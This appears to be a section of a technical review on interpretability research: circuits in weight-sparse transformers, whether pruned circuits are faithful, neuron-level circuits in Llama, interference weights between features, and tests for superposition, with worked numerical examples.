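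Another obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Graphics processors multiply dense blocks of numbers quickly but handle scattered nonzero values inefficiently. On an H100 chip, the units for dense blocks perform about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip.

### Quotation marks and brackets

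The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, which compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens and copies the values of the tokens that match best.

Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal as a key and the second as a value. Its query is nearly constant, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which makes the model more likely to predict the matching mark.

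The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues find this encouraging because someone might be able to trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. But the other 32 edges could belong to other behaviours. The researchers also found that only some of the circuit's nodes were monosemantic on the full training data.

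Their clearest example, which they say they picked for its clarity, is a channel that is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. If "inside double quotes" and "inside single quotes" are two features, this is the smallest case of superposition described at the start, with one stored as $+1$ and the other as $-1$. It works almost perfectly because the two features hardly ever occur together. But the channel has only one feature if "type of quotation mark" counts as a single signed feature. The example shows how much a count of features per channel depends on what someone decides to call a feature.

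A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to one residual channel as the list's depth. A later head predicts two closing brackets if this depth exceeds a threshold.

Gao and colleagues predicted mistakes from the fact that an average depends on the length of the text. Suppose one open bracket in 20 tokens gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.10, and the threshold for treating a list as nested lies in between. A nested list with two open brackets in 40 tokens also averages 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat list. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should make the list look nested. Both attacks worked, and the long-list attack worked on the full, unpruned model and even on dense models of similar ability.

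This is stronger evidence than an ablation, because the circuit predicted surprising behaviour of the whole model on new inputs. But the explanation covers only six channels, with 283 edges to the rest of the network, and leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons with another 1,217 edges.

### The sharing that remains

Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the sharing that remained in the harder tasks. A little superposition may be an advantage, in which case more training or better optimisation wouldn't remove it. Or the models may be too narrow, since their layers have thousands of units while large sparse autoencoders have millions. If the second explanation is right, the sharing should disappear as models get wider, but this is hard to check because sparse training takes so much compute.

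Gao and colleagues also found that weight sparsity lets a model have more active units before its features become polysemantic. This may be why keeping one activation in four was enough for them, while Korznikov and colleagues kept eight out of 8,192. However, the evidence Gao and colleagues cite compares pretraining loss with circuit size, and doesn't directly measure how many features each unit represents. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, while too much made it worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that routing tokens to experts could similarly let a model have more nonzero weights without returning to computation in superposition.

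Some features carry information in their strength as well as their presence. To see how common this is, the researchers forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values, which worked for many tasks but not all. The depth channel, for example, needs different values for text outside a list, inside one list and inside a nested list. These levels don't imply superposition, since depth is a single quantity. But two unrelated features could also share a neuron that fires weakly for one and strongly for the other, so a complete explanation of a neuron must cover how strongly it fires as well as when.

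The results of this test were noisy, but increasing the number of nonzero weights at a fixed model size generally made features easier to reduce to two values. It also made circuits larger, so it improved one reasonable measure of interpretability while worsening another.

Gao and colleagues also warn that simplifying a circuit by hand can hide superposition. In the bracket circuit, they removed some nodes that seemed redundant and scaled up others to compensate. Suppose, for example, that feature A activates neurons 1 and 2, feature B activates neurons 1 and 3, and the next layer detects A when the activations of neurons 1 and 2 add up to two. On a task where B never occurs, neuron 2 looks redundant. Someone could delete it, double neuron 1's activation and conclude that neuron 1 represents A. But on inputs with B and not A, the simplified circuit would still detect A.

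To check for this, Gao and colleagues examined the depth channel on the whole training distribution. Two successive attention layers write to it, and the second seemed only to amplify the first. Setting the second layer's contribution to zero raised the loss by 0.004 nats per token, while replacing it with a linear function of the first layer's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007. The linear function therefore accounts for more than four fifths of the effect, and they conclude that the two layers are unlikely to hold different features there in superposition. A similar check on the other rescaled channel left about a fifth of the effect unexplained. These checks make it unlikely that either channel has a substantial second use, but the unexplained part of the effect could still include a minor one.

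*the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post about the same project, argues that sparse weights guarantee sparse interactions with no "interference weights", meaning connections that exist only because unrelated features overlap. This holds if every neuron and channel represents only one feature. But if features share nodes, a nonzero weight that is useful for one feature will also carry interference from another, as in the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues.

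### Bridges to dense models

Because large sparse models are impractical, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model along with "bridges" that translate between the two models' residual streams before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder from dense to sparse activations and a decoder back. The training loss penalizes translation errors. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of a forward pass that starts in one model and finishes in the other.

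In one test, the prompt contained a double quotation mark, but the researchers set a sparse channel that represented the type of quotation mark to its value for a single one. They used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, and the dense model's probability of a single mark rose steeply. A second test changed a channel that distinguishes lines starting with words like `while` from lines starting with `return`. The dense model's prediction moved in the right direction, but less strongly.

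The dense model therefore uses directions that correspond to these sparse channels. But it may compute them differently, because two models can reach the same intermediate result by different steps. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and hope that later comparisons through bridges could reveal how dense models use superposition.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

In early 2026, Drori repeated the work in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, using two-layer models trained on simple children's stories. In three sparse models, between one in 500 and one in 64 weights were nonzero. In the first task, the model had to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and the same sentence about Mia with "she". In the second, the sentence mentioned two people, and the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match whoever was mentioned first. In the third,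 it had to choose between a full stop and a question mark.

The main result mostly held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. Drori counted nodes rather than edges, so the automatic reduction in edges from sparse weights can't explain these differences.

But the pruning method also found circuits for behaviour that the model doesn't have. Drori changed the first task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". About 30 nodes were enough to do this with more than 95% accuracy, while the real task needed about ten. So finding a 30-node circuit for a task is not enough to show that the model performs it.

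Gao and colleagues argued that replacing nodes' activations with their averages was unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because unusual activations should harm performance more often than they help. That may be true of a typical set of deleted nodes, but pruning searches for exceptional sets. A network with 20,000 nodes has more than $10^{96}$ possible subsets of 30 nodes, so an optimiser has many chances to find a combination that produces the desired output by unusual means.

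Circuits for the real tasks could also work differently from the model. In one circuit, an attention head that normally attends to the person's name attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its remaining value channels were almost inactive on everything except names, so it could average over the whole sentence instead of finding the name.

Individual nodes changed their meaning too. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. A clear meaning that appears only after pruning isn't evidence that the full model has a dedicated node for the feature.

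Drori's last test used the task with two people. All the pruning examples paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied only on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely on same-gender prompts. Adding such prompts to the pruning data would probably have prevented this mistake, but researchers don't always know which alternative rules to test.

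Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful, although the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. One commenter had found in other experiments that averages gave smaller circuits than zeros. The nonsense result therefore raises serious doubt about the published circuits but doesn't show that any particular one is wrong.

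### How normalisation makes circuits look smaller

One reason for the misleading circuits is that normalisation rescales the residual stream before the model's output, much as it rescaled weak activations in the SoLU models. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 2, and the whole stream has a length of 10. Scaling the stream to length one reduces the signal to 0.2. If pruning keeps only two of those nodes, their signal is 0.2 before normalisation. If pruning also removes enough other activity to shrink the whole stream to length one, normalisation leaves the signal at 0.2, so the two nodes appear to contribute as much as all 20 did.

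This is a particular problem when searching for superposition. A feature spread over 20 nodes would seem to use only two, and the circuit would seem more specialised than the model. The scale that Gao and colleagues fit to the outputs could have a similar effect by amplifying a weak answer.

Drori tested the explanation by recording the scaling factors from the full model and using them in the pruned one. The circuits became much larger. They did better on the same-gender prompts in a model with a 3,072-dimensional stream but worse in a 1,024-dimensional model, so fixing the scale did not reliably make circuits faithful. Each model had separately chosen pruning settings, and unlucky settings may have contributed to the difference.

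Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, used a similar correction with image transformers, so that normalisation could not amplify a circuit's activations more than the full model's. Zhang also trimmed the circuits until they reproduced their own models equally well before comparing them. Removing 70% or 90% of a trained model's weights did not make the circuits for recognising image classes any smaller. The dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of its nodes on average, and those of the main pruned models contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more.

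The pruned circuits contained three to nine times fewer weights, but only because the models had fewer weights overall. The circuits were also no more separate from one another. Relative to circuit size, the set of nodes shared by at least 90% of them stayed about the same at 70% sparsity and grew by about 11% at 90% sparsity.

These models were trained with dense weights and made sparse afterwards, so their neurons may have kept the roles they had already learned. Gao and colleagues also start with dense weights, but they remove most of them during the first half of training, which gives the network time to reorganise. Zhang's result doesn't contradict theirs, but it confirms that the number of edges can fall without any fall in the number of nodes or their overlap.

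### Ablations that cancel

A commenter on Drori's post proposed a more general explanation. In a large network, an optimiser can delete several nodes that matter individually but whose effects cancel. Suppose three nodes contribute $+2$, $+4$ and $-4$ to the score of the right answer, and the model answers correctly if the total is positive. Deleting the last two leaves the score at $2$, so the first node appears to be the whole circuit. But the second node also matters, because deleting it alone changes the score to $-2$ and makes the model answer incorrectly.

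The proposed remedy is to delete only some of the nodes outside the circuit at a time. Stochastic ablation selects these nodes at random, while adversarial ablation uses an optimiser to find the selection that does the most damage. In the example, the adversary would delete the second node and keep the third. A circuit of the first two nodes would survive, because its score is 6 without the third node and 2 with it. The commenter recommended using one adversarial selection for a whole batch of inputs, since a separate selection for each input might break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise.

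Bushnaq and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, show how much this can matter. They split the weight matrices of a dense four-layer language model into simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Given "The princess lost", the full model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They extracted one circuit for this prediction by deleting all the other parts together, and another with random and adversarial ablation. The first had six parts and the second had 150. The probabilities of "her" were:

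| Ablation of the remaining parts | Six-part circuit | 150-part circuit |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| adversarial | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six parts looked like a convincing explanation, but they were incomplete. Some carried the princess's gender to the next token, others detected that a pronoun could follow "lost", and together they predicted "her" after "The lady lost". But they could not suppress other computations in the model that favour different words, and the adversary switched those on. Random ablation did not expose the problem, so only the stricter remedy worked in this case. Even the 150-part circuit lost some accuracy against the adversary, so it was also incomplete.

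Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same weakness affects many other methods that find circuits by masking. But their test used a dense model, so it doesn't show how much the circuits of weight-sparse models would grow. The successful attacks on the bracket counter also independently support at least one of those circuits.

Drori concluded from the replication that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but that the results provide little evidence about the value of sparse training. Sparse models might still have smaller circuits than dense ones under a stricter method. Drori proposed finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and repeating the comparison.

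Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) later raised a different doubt in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They trained a weight-sparse model the size of GPT-2 Small and extracted circuits for four language tasks. On two of the tasks, the circuits were sufficient but not necessary, because ablating them hardly affected the model's performance or even improved it. The researchers also split each matrix of an existing dense model into two sparse ones and fine-tuned the result. Circuits from this second model were necessary on all four tasks, and it reached about the same loss with less than 1% of the training data.

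The result applies only loosely to the models of Gao and colleagues. Yan and colleagues left about a third of the weights nonzero and did not constrain activations to be sparse. They also selected nodes by estimating each one's effect on the answer. In Gao and colleagues' tests, this kind of method had produced much larger circuits than learned masks did. Yan and colleagues caution against assuming that the units in their own sparse matrices are monosemantic.

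### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing tasks or searching for circuits. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a large collection of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then examined the most affected places and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify when the weight matters. For example, one function returned "true" whenever the current token was `import` or `from`.

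To test a function $f$, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ was true. If $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight and $L_f$ the loss with this partial removal, the recovery is

$$r(f) = 1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}.$$

Suppose removing the weight completely raises the loss by 0.0010, but restoring it where $f$ is true reduces the increase to 0.0001, a recovery of 0.9. The researchers also restored the weight only where $f$ was false, which should recover very little. A weight passed if the recovery was at least 0.75 when it was restored where $f$ was true and at most 0.25 when it was restored where $f$ was false. The function also had to be false on at least half of the text, which excluded descriptions that were almost always true.

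They tested the sparse code model of Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's work, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. The percentages of sampled nonzero MLP weights that passed were:

| Model | Text used to write the function | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
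| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), an abstract of the study for the machine learning conference ICML, gave pass rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The stricter test more than halved the sparse models' pass rate but widened the relative gap between sparse and dense models. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss passed the stricter test. Changing the language model that wrote the functions shifted the looser pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but never changed the order of the four models.

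Single weights also showed differences that aren't visible in a neuron's activation. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights had separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron for speech verbs had positive inputs for words like "said" and "whispered" and negative ones for "thought" and "believed". Both neurons combine many inputs for what looks like one purpose, so differently labelled connections don't imply that a neuron represents unrelated features.

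However, a weight can pass this test without being monosemantic, because the test shows only that someone can describe concisely when the weight matters. The functions could list several alternatives, and one checked whether the token was "th", "ode" or "b". A short list like this can perfectly predict the effects of a weight that matters for a few unrelated tokens.

A low score is also hard to interpret. One weight in the quotation circuit scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, because the same mark can open or close a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the function could also use the preceding eight tokens. The functions couldn't express broad meanings or track a long passage, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their percentages as a lower limit. Some of the remaining 85% of weights in the code model may serve several unrelated features, while others may serve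 one feature that is too complicated for a short function, and the score can't distinguish between them.

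## Ordinary language models: circuits of few neurons and interference between them

Arora and colleagues, whose subject-verb circuit came up in the introduction, argue that ordinary models already use only a few neurons for each behaviour, which would make sparse training less necessary. In models trained with no sparsity constraint, they found neuron circuits as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features. But a model can use few neurons on each input and still have dense, entangled connections between its neurons.

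### Neurons before and after mixing

In earlier comparisons, circuits made of neurons seemed much larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to the comparisons describing an MLP layer by its output vector instead of its neurons' activations. For example, if the only active neuron has an activation of 2 and output weights (0.5, −1, 0.3, 0.8), the layer's output is (1, −2, 0.6, 1.6), which looks like four active units.

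Arora and colleagues' main model, Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 MLP layers with 14,336 neurons each, and one neuron can change all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream. Features have a special reason to align with neurons, but not with those coordinates. When Arora and colleagues used the MLP activations instead of the MLP outputs, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

Neurons in this model differ slightly from the ones described so far. Each computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth function called SiLU, and multiplies the result by the other sum. Its activation can therefore be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

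### Estimating every neuron's effect at once

Ablating 458,752 neurons one at a time, at every token, would take far too long. Arora and colleagues estimate all the effects together with a method called RelP. The inputs come in pairs, such as "The parents" and "The parent". The quantity to explain is the logit difference $m$, which is the model's raw score for the right verb form ("are") minus its score for the wrong one ("is"). If a neuron has activation $v(x)$ on the original input and $v(x')$ on its partner, its attribution is

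$$\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

averaged over all pairs. For example, a neuron that goes from 1 to 3 when the subject becomes plural, and adds 0.2 to the logit difference per unit of activation, has an attribution of 0.4.

An ordinary gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but it can be misleading for larger ones because the network is nonlinear. RelP therefore computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model, where the attention patterns, the normalisation's scaling factors and SiLU's multiplier are fixed at their values for the current input.

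Each neuron still multiplies two sums together, so multiplying the gradient by the input would count every contribution twice. Suppose the two sums are $2x$ and $x$, and SiLU's multiplier is 1. The activation is $2x^2$, which is 18 at $x=3$. The gradient there is 12, and multiplying it by the input gives 36. RelP halves the gradient, so the contributions add up to the actual activation.

The usual alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs. Arora and colleagues used ten points, so integrated gradients needed ten backward passes through the model, while RelP needed one. They used the simplified copy only to rank the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

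### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

The test sentences follow four patterns, from "The parents" to harder ones like "The secretaries near the cars", where the model has to ignore the second noun. Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons on 300 pairs per pattern and tested them on 40 others. They kept the highest-ranked neurons and set all the others to their average activations. If $m(C)$ is the average logit difference with only circuit $C$ intact, $m(M)$ the difference in the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ the difference with every neuron ablated, then

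$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the whole effect. They also ablated the circuit and kept everything else, which should bring the same ratio to 0.

About 200 neurons came close to both ideals, and circuits of autoencoder features were about the same size. Each neuron counts separately at each token, so the circuit has at most about 200 different neurons, fewer than one in 2,000. Circuits of neurons were also small when the ranking used unpaired sentences. In the Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters, circuits of neurons were again much smaller than circuits of output coordinates and close in size to circuits of autoencoder features.

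The method also worked on questions that take two steps, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attributions for this question. They chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. Only the group for the general concept of a state never changed the top answer.

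The strongest version of the argument is that ordinary training already concentrates each behaviour in a few neurons, and that replacing those neurons with autoencoder features makes the circuits no smaller. Autoencoders also take extra compute to train and reconstruct the activations imperfectly, whereas the model computes with the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer architectures may favour this concentration, since gated neurons like Llama's might represent more features without becoming less sparse.

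The result rules out superposition by the random-sign codes described earlier for the information in these circuits. Those codes spread each feature equally over every neuron in the layer, so 200 neurons could not come close to the full model in carrying the singular or plural signal. The circuits could still use codes that give each feature a small block of neurons.

### What the small circuits leave out

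The circuits are small partly because the test requires little of them. It replaces the ablated neurons' values with averages over sentences of the same kind, so those neurons still carry everything the sentences have in common, including that a verb is likely to come next. The circuit only has to supply what varies, which is whether the subject is singular or plural. Gao and colleagues used averages over general training data, which preserve much less, so the sizes of the two kinds of circuit aren't comparable. The attention layers also remain intact here, and ablating all the other neurons together can hide effects that cancel each other out, as in the weight-sparse models.

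An average logit difference can hide errors too. If the full model's difference is 4 on each of two sentences and the circuit's differences are 7 and 1, faithfulness is still 1. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) criticises the use of logit differences for a related reason: a circuit of one size can score far above 1 and offset a poor score at another size. The paper adds a measure of how often the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one. Its method learns a single ranking of components by testing the ranking with circuits of randomly chosen sizes during training. Rankings learned on one task also worked on related tasks, so those tasks share some important components.

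A circuit with few neurons can also have many connections. For a task as simple as choosing between "has" and "have", Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and needed about 100,000 connections between those neurons to reach 80% faithfulness, an average of 100 outgoing connections per neuron.

The bigger gap concerns superposition itself. Suppose Llama has a million behaviours, each using 200 neurons chosen at random. Every neuron then takes part in about 436 behaviours. But two circuits share an average of only

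$$\frac{200^2}{458{,}752}\approx 0.09$$

neurons. Someone who compared a dozen of these circuits would find about six shared neurons among 2,400, and could easily conclude that each behaviour had neurons of its own.

Some of the individual neurons seem to have several uses. One is positive on the English word "it" and negative on Russian words such as those for "person" and "which". Another is positive after names joined by "and", as in "Chen and Sandino", and negative on plural forms in other languages. In each case, two features may share the neuron, one as $+1$ and the other as $-1$. But both uses of the second neuron involve plurals, so it could instead represent one signed feature.

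Addition gives a clearer view because every possible input is known. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For each possible last digit of the answer, at least one neuron had attribution scores that correctly ranked a random sum with that digit against a random sum without it at least 90% of the time. One neuron picked out sums ending in 1 almost perfectly, but its automatic description, which comes from general text, is only about the word "and" before lists. By contrast, the neuron for sums ending in 7 had a description about years like 2017, which suggests a single concept of numbers ending in 7.

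The neuron for sums ending in 1 may have a second, unrelated use, or the description may be bad. Other neurons were each used for two neighbouring digits, one for 6 and 7 and another for 8 and 9, so the model must use additional neurons to tell those answers apart. Even in a small, regular task, single neurons don't always match single features.

### Unwanted links through a narrow stream

Connections between neurons raise a further problem, because neurons in different MLP layers have no direct weights between them and interact only through the residual stream. If unit $j$ writes $w_j$ and unit $i$ reads with $r_i$, the strength of the link between them is

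$$U_{ij}=\langle r_i,w_j\rangle.$$

This is called a virtual weight, and it can also connect learned features instead of neurons. When there are more units than dimensions, many unrelated units end up linked. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these unwanted links interference weights. They use the term weight superposition for the underlying situation, in which the connections between features have to share a smaller set of actual weights.

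Take three features that write to a two-dimensional stream along unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1=(1,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Three later units should each copy one feature, and each reads along that feature's direction. The links are:

| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
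| To unit 1 | 1 | −1/2 (unwanted) | −1/2 (unwanted) |
| To unit 2 | −1/2 (unwanted) | 1 | −1/2 (unwanted) |
| To unit 3 | −1/2 (unwanted) | −1/2 (unwanted) | 1 |

Six of the nine links are unwanted. If only feature 1 is present, the units receive 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a ReLU removes the interference by setting the two negative values to zero. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the units receive 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both features are output at half strength. Better training can't fix this, because no vectors in two dimensions can make all six unwanted links zero while keeping the other three at 1.

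Llama has about 206 million pairs of neurons between any two MLP layers, all connected through 4,096 dimensions. Random directions in that many dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016, so almost every pair has a small accidental link. The problem is worse in the TopK transformer, whose 8,192 neurons per layer write to only 256 dimensions, although few of its links are in use at any moment.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows that interference can help when features are correlated, because their overlap can reinforce the signal. If texts that mention snow usually also mention cold, a little of "snow" leaking into the reading for "cold" will usually shift that reading in the right direction. Whether interference is harmful therefore depends on the data as well as on the angle between the features' directions.

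### Two ways to define interference

Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a link's weight and the ideal weight it would have in a larger network that didn't have to squeeze its features through the stream. The second is based on how much the loss changes when that link alone is removed. If a link's weight should be 1 but is only 0.8, it contains −0.2 of interference under the first definition, but the whole link is useful under the second.

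They tested these ideas by reinterpreting the 2022 toy network as a circuit that should connect each feature only to itself. They trained two copies, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The useful links were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same pattern in the links between learned features and output tokens in two small language models, which suggests that real models have interference weights too.

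In that toy network, the largest links were the useful ones, so ignoring small links would have removed most of the interference. Olah and colleagues then built a harder case, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a random pattern of useful links. Useful and unwanted links overlapped in size there, and also for a feature for base64-encoded text in Bricken and colleagues' language model, so a cutoff by size would either keep interference or delete useful links. Scores that account for how often and how strongly a link is used looked like promising substitutes for measuring the loss, and they need less compute. The note is informal, and Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat all of its results with low confidence.

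They also doubt that the weights of a compressed network are the sum of the weights for its separate tasks. Suppose two features share one dimension as $+1$ and $-1$, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, but summing a separate weight of 2 for each would give 4. Shi and colleagues point out that this also calls into question the method of Braun and colleagues, which splits weights into components that add up to the original. Nobody has tested whether that method separates real connections from interference when the interference is known.

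### Three hundred million links in a tiny model

The 2026 follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looks for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model has 1,024 MLP neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. A transcoder with 4,096 features replaces the MLP layer. Writing out every link between tokens, positions, features and outputs, including links through attention, expands the model's parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

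The researchers, Turner, Wu and Batson, gave each link two scores. *Effectiveness* is how much the link changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a link of strength $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to an output token with probability $p$, they estimate it as

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big].$$

A strong link can therefore have almost no effect if the model already gives its token a very low probability. With $s=1$, a link of strength 2 to a token with probability 0.00001 scores 0.00002. A link of strength 1 to a token with probability 0.3 scores about 0.1, over 5,000 times as much.

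*Helpfulness* is the average increase in the loss when the link is removed. On a single token, the increase is

$$\ln\!\big(1-p(1-e^{-sw})\big)+\begin{cases}sw & \text{if the link's token is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $sw=2$ and $p=0.01$, removing the link lowers the loss by 0.009 nats when its token is wrong and raises it by 1.99 nats when its token is right. The link therefore lowers the average loss if its token is right more than about once in 230 times.

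The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct link from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so the link can only make predictions worse. It remains because it rarely matters; it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective links from "IN". Sorting the links by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often. The example involves only tokens and outputs, so it doesn't depend on whether the transcoder found the right features.

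The largest links are sometimes useful. A feature for Chinese text had its largest links to pieces of Chinese characters, and these links were very helpful. A feature for the ends of French and other European words, however, had its largest links to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved those down, but other harmful links remained among the helpful ones.

To see how common this is, the researchers measured the helpfulness of 1,111 links spanning the full range of effectiveness. The least effective links did almost nothing, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each group of links, the most effective helpful link was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training apparently corrects harmful links only once they affect the predictions enough.

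They then removed links from the whole model, starting with the least effective:

| Links kept | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.01 |
| 15% | 0.07 |

Keeping only 1% of the links, about as many as the original model has parameters, made the model much worse.

A better score would probably not help much, because so many links are useful. In a random sample of 7,765 links, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many of these effects were tiny. The most helpful 2.4% of links accounted for 90% of the total benefit, and the top 13.6% accounted for 99%. Even 2.4% is about eight million links, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. These estimates add up the effects of removing links one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

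### Sparse for one input, dense for all inputs

The same tiny model looks extremely sparse on any single token. Its input has 5,120 units, one for each vocabulary token and one for each position, and exactly two are active at a time. So only 0.04% of the direct links from inputs to outputs can affect a given prediction. But a description of the model for all inputs has to include the links from every token, and a large share of those are useful for some input.

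The small circuits in Llama are therefore compatible with the dense graph of links in the tiny transformer. The circuits list what matters for one prompt or one kind of sentence, while the graph covers everything the model might do. Olah and colleagues say they turned to studying prompts one at a time mainly to avoid interference weights. A link between two features that never occur together can look important in a full list of weights, but it doesn't show up when studying a single prompt.

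However, a dense graph doesn't prove superposition, because the links may just connect the wrong units. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens that end a word makes each of 1,000 tokens that begin a word more likely. Direct links would need a million weights to represent this, but links through a single intermediate feature for "a word has just ended" would need only 2,000. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of units could make their model much sparser, and they acknowledge that several of their transcoder's features had more than one meaning.

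Sparse weights reduce accidental links, but less than the small number of nonzero weights suggests. Suppose one neuron writes to four of the 2,048 channels in a weight-sparse model's residual stream, and a later neuron reads from four, all chosen at random. The chance that they share a channel is about 0.8%, so nearly all links are exactly zero. If the neurons instead use 30 channels each, the chance rises to 36%, even though each neuron uses less than 2% of the channels. Training doesn't choose channels at random, and it could give unrelated neurons separate channels, but a model with very few nonzero weights can still have a dense graph of links between its neurons.

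## Tests that could find superposition in a sparse network

A network can have small circuits, clear labels and sparse weights even if its features share neurons. Running tests on a layer with known features helps show which ones could reveal the sharing. The nine-neuron code described earlier is small enough for this. It stores 12 features, each on the three neurons of one line in a grid, and every neuron belongs to four features.

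### Tests that detect only sparsity

Counting active neurons doesn't show whether features share neurons. One feature activates three of the nine neurons in this code, but three features would also activate three of nine neurons in a layer where each feature has its own neuron.

Kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, has the same problem. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. For a neuron that is on for a fraction $q$ of inputs and otherwise off, it equals $1/(q(1-q)) - 3$. If each input contains exactly one of the 12 features, and all are equally common, each neuron is on a third of the time and has a kurtosis of 1.5. A neuron with only one feature, present in a third of inputs, has the same kurtosis.

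Kurtosis does matter in a toy model by Scherlis and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues describe. In that model, sharing dimensions can be the best solution only if the features' kurtosis is above 3. The 12 features here have a kurtosis of about 10. But applying this criterion requires knowing the features, which are unknown in a trained network, and it concerns whether sharing would help, not whether the network does it.

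### What the strongest examples leave out

If a neuron responds to four features, labelling it by the texts that activate it most strongly can reveal one feature and miss the other three. Suppose one feature causes 97% of the neuron's activations and the others cause 1% each. There is a 54% chance that 20 random texts that activate the neuron will all show the common feature. If that feature also activates the neuron slightly more strongly than the others do, the top 20 texts will all show it.

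Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe a neuron in a language model with 70 million parameters that responded to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". When they searched ten billion tokens for its strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 came from German words beginning with "Schönhe".

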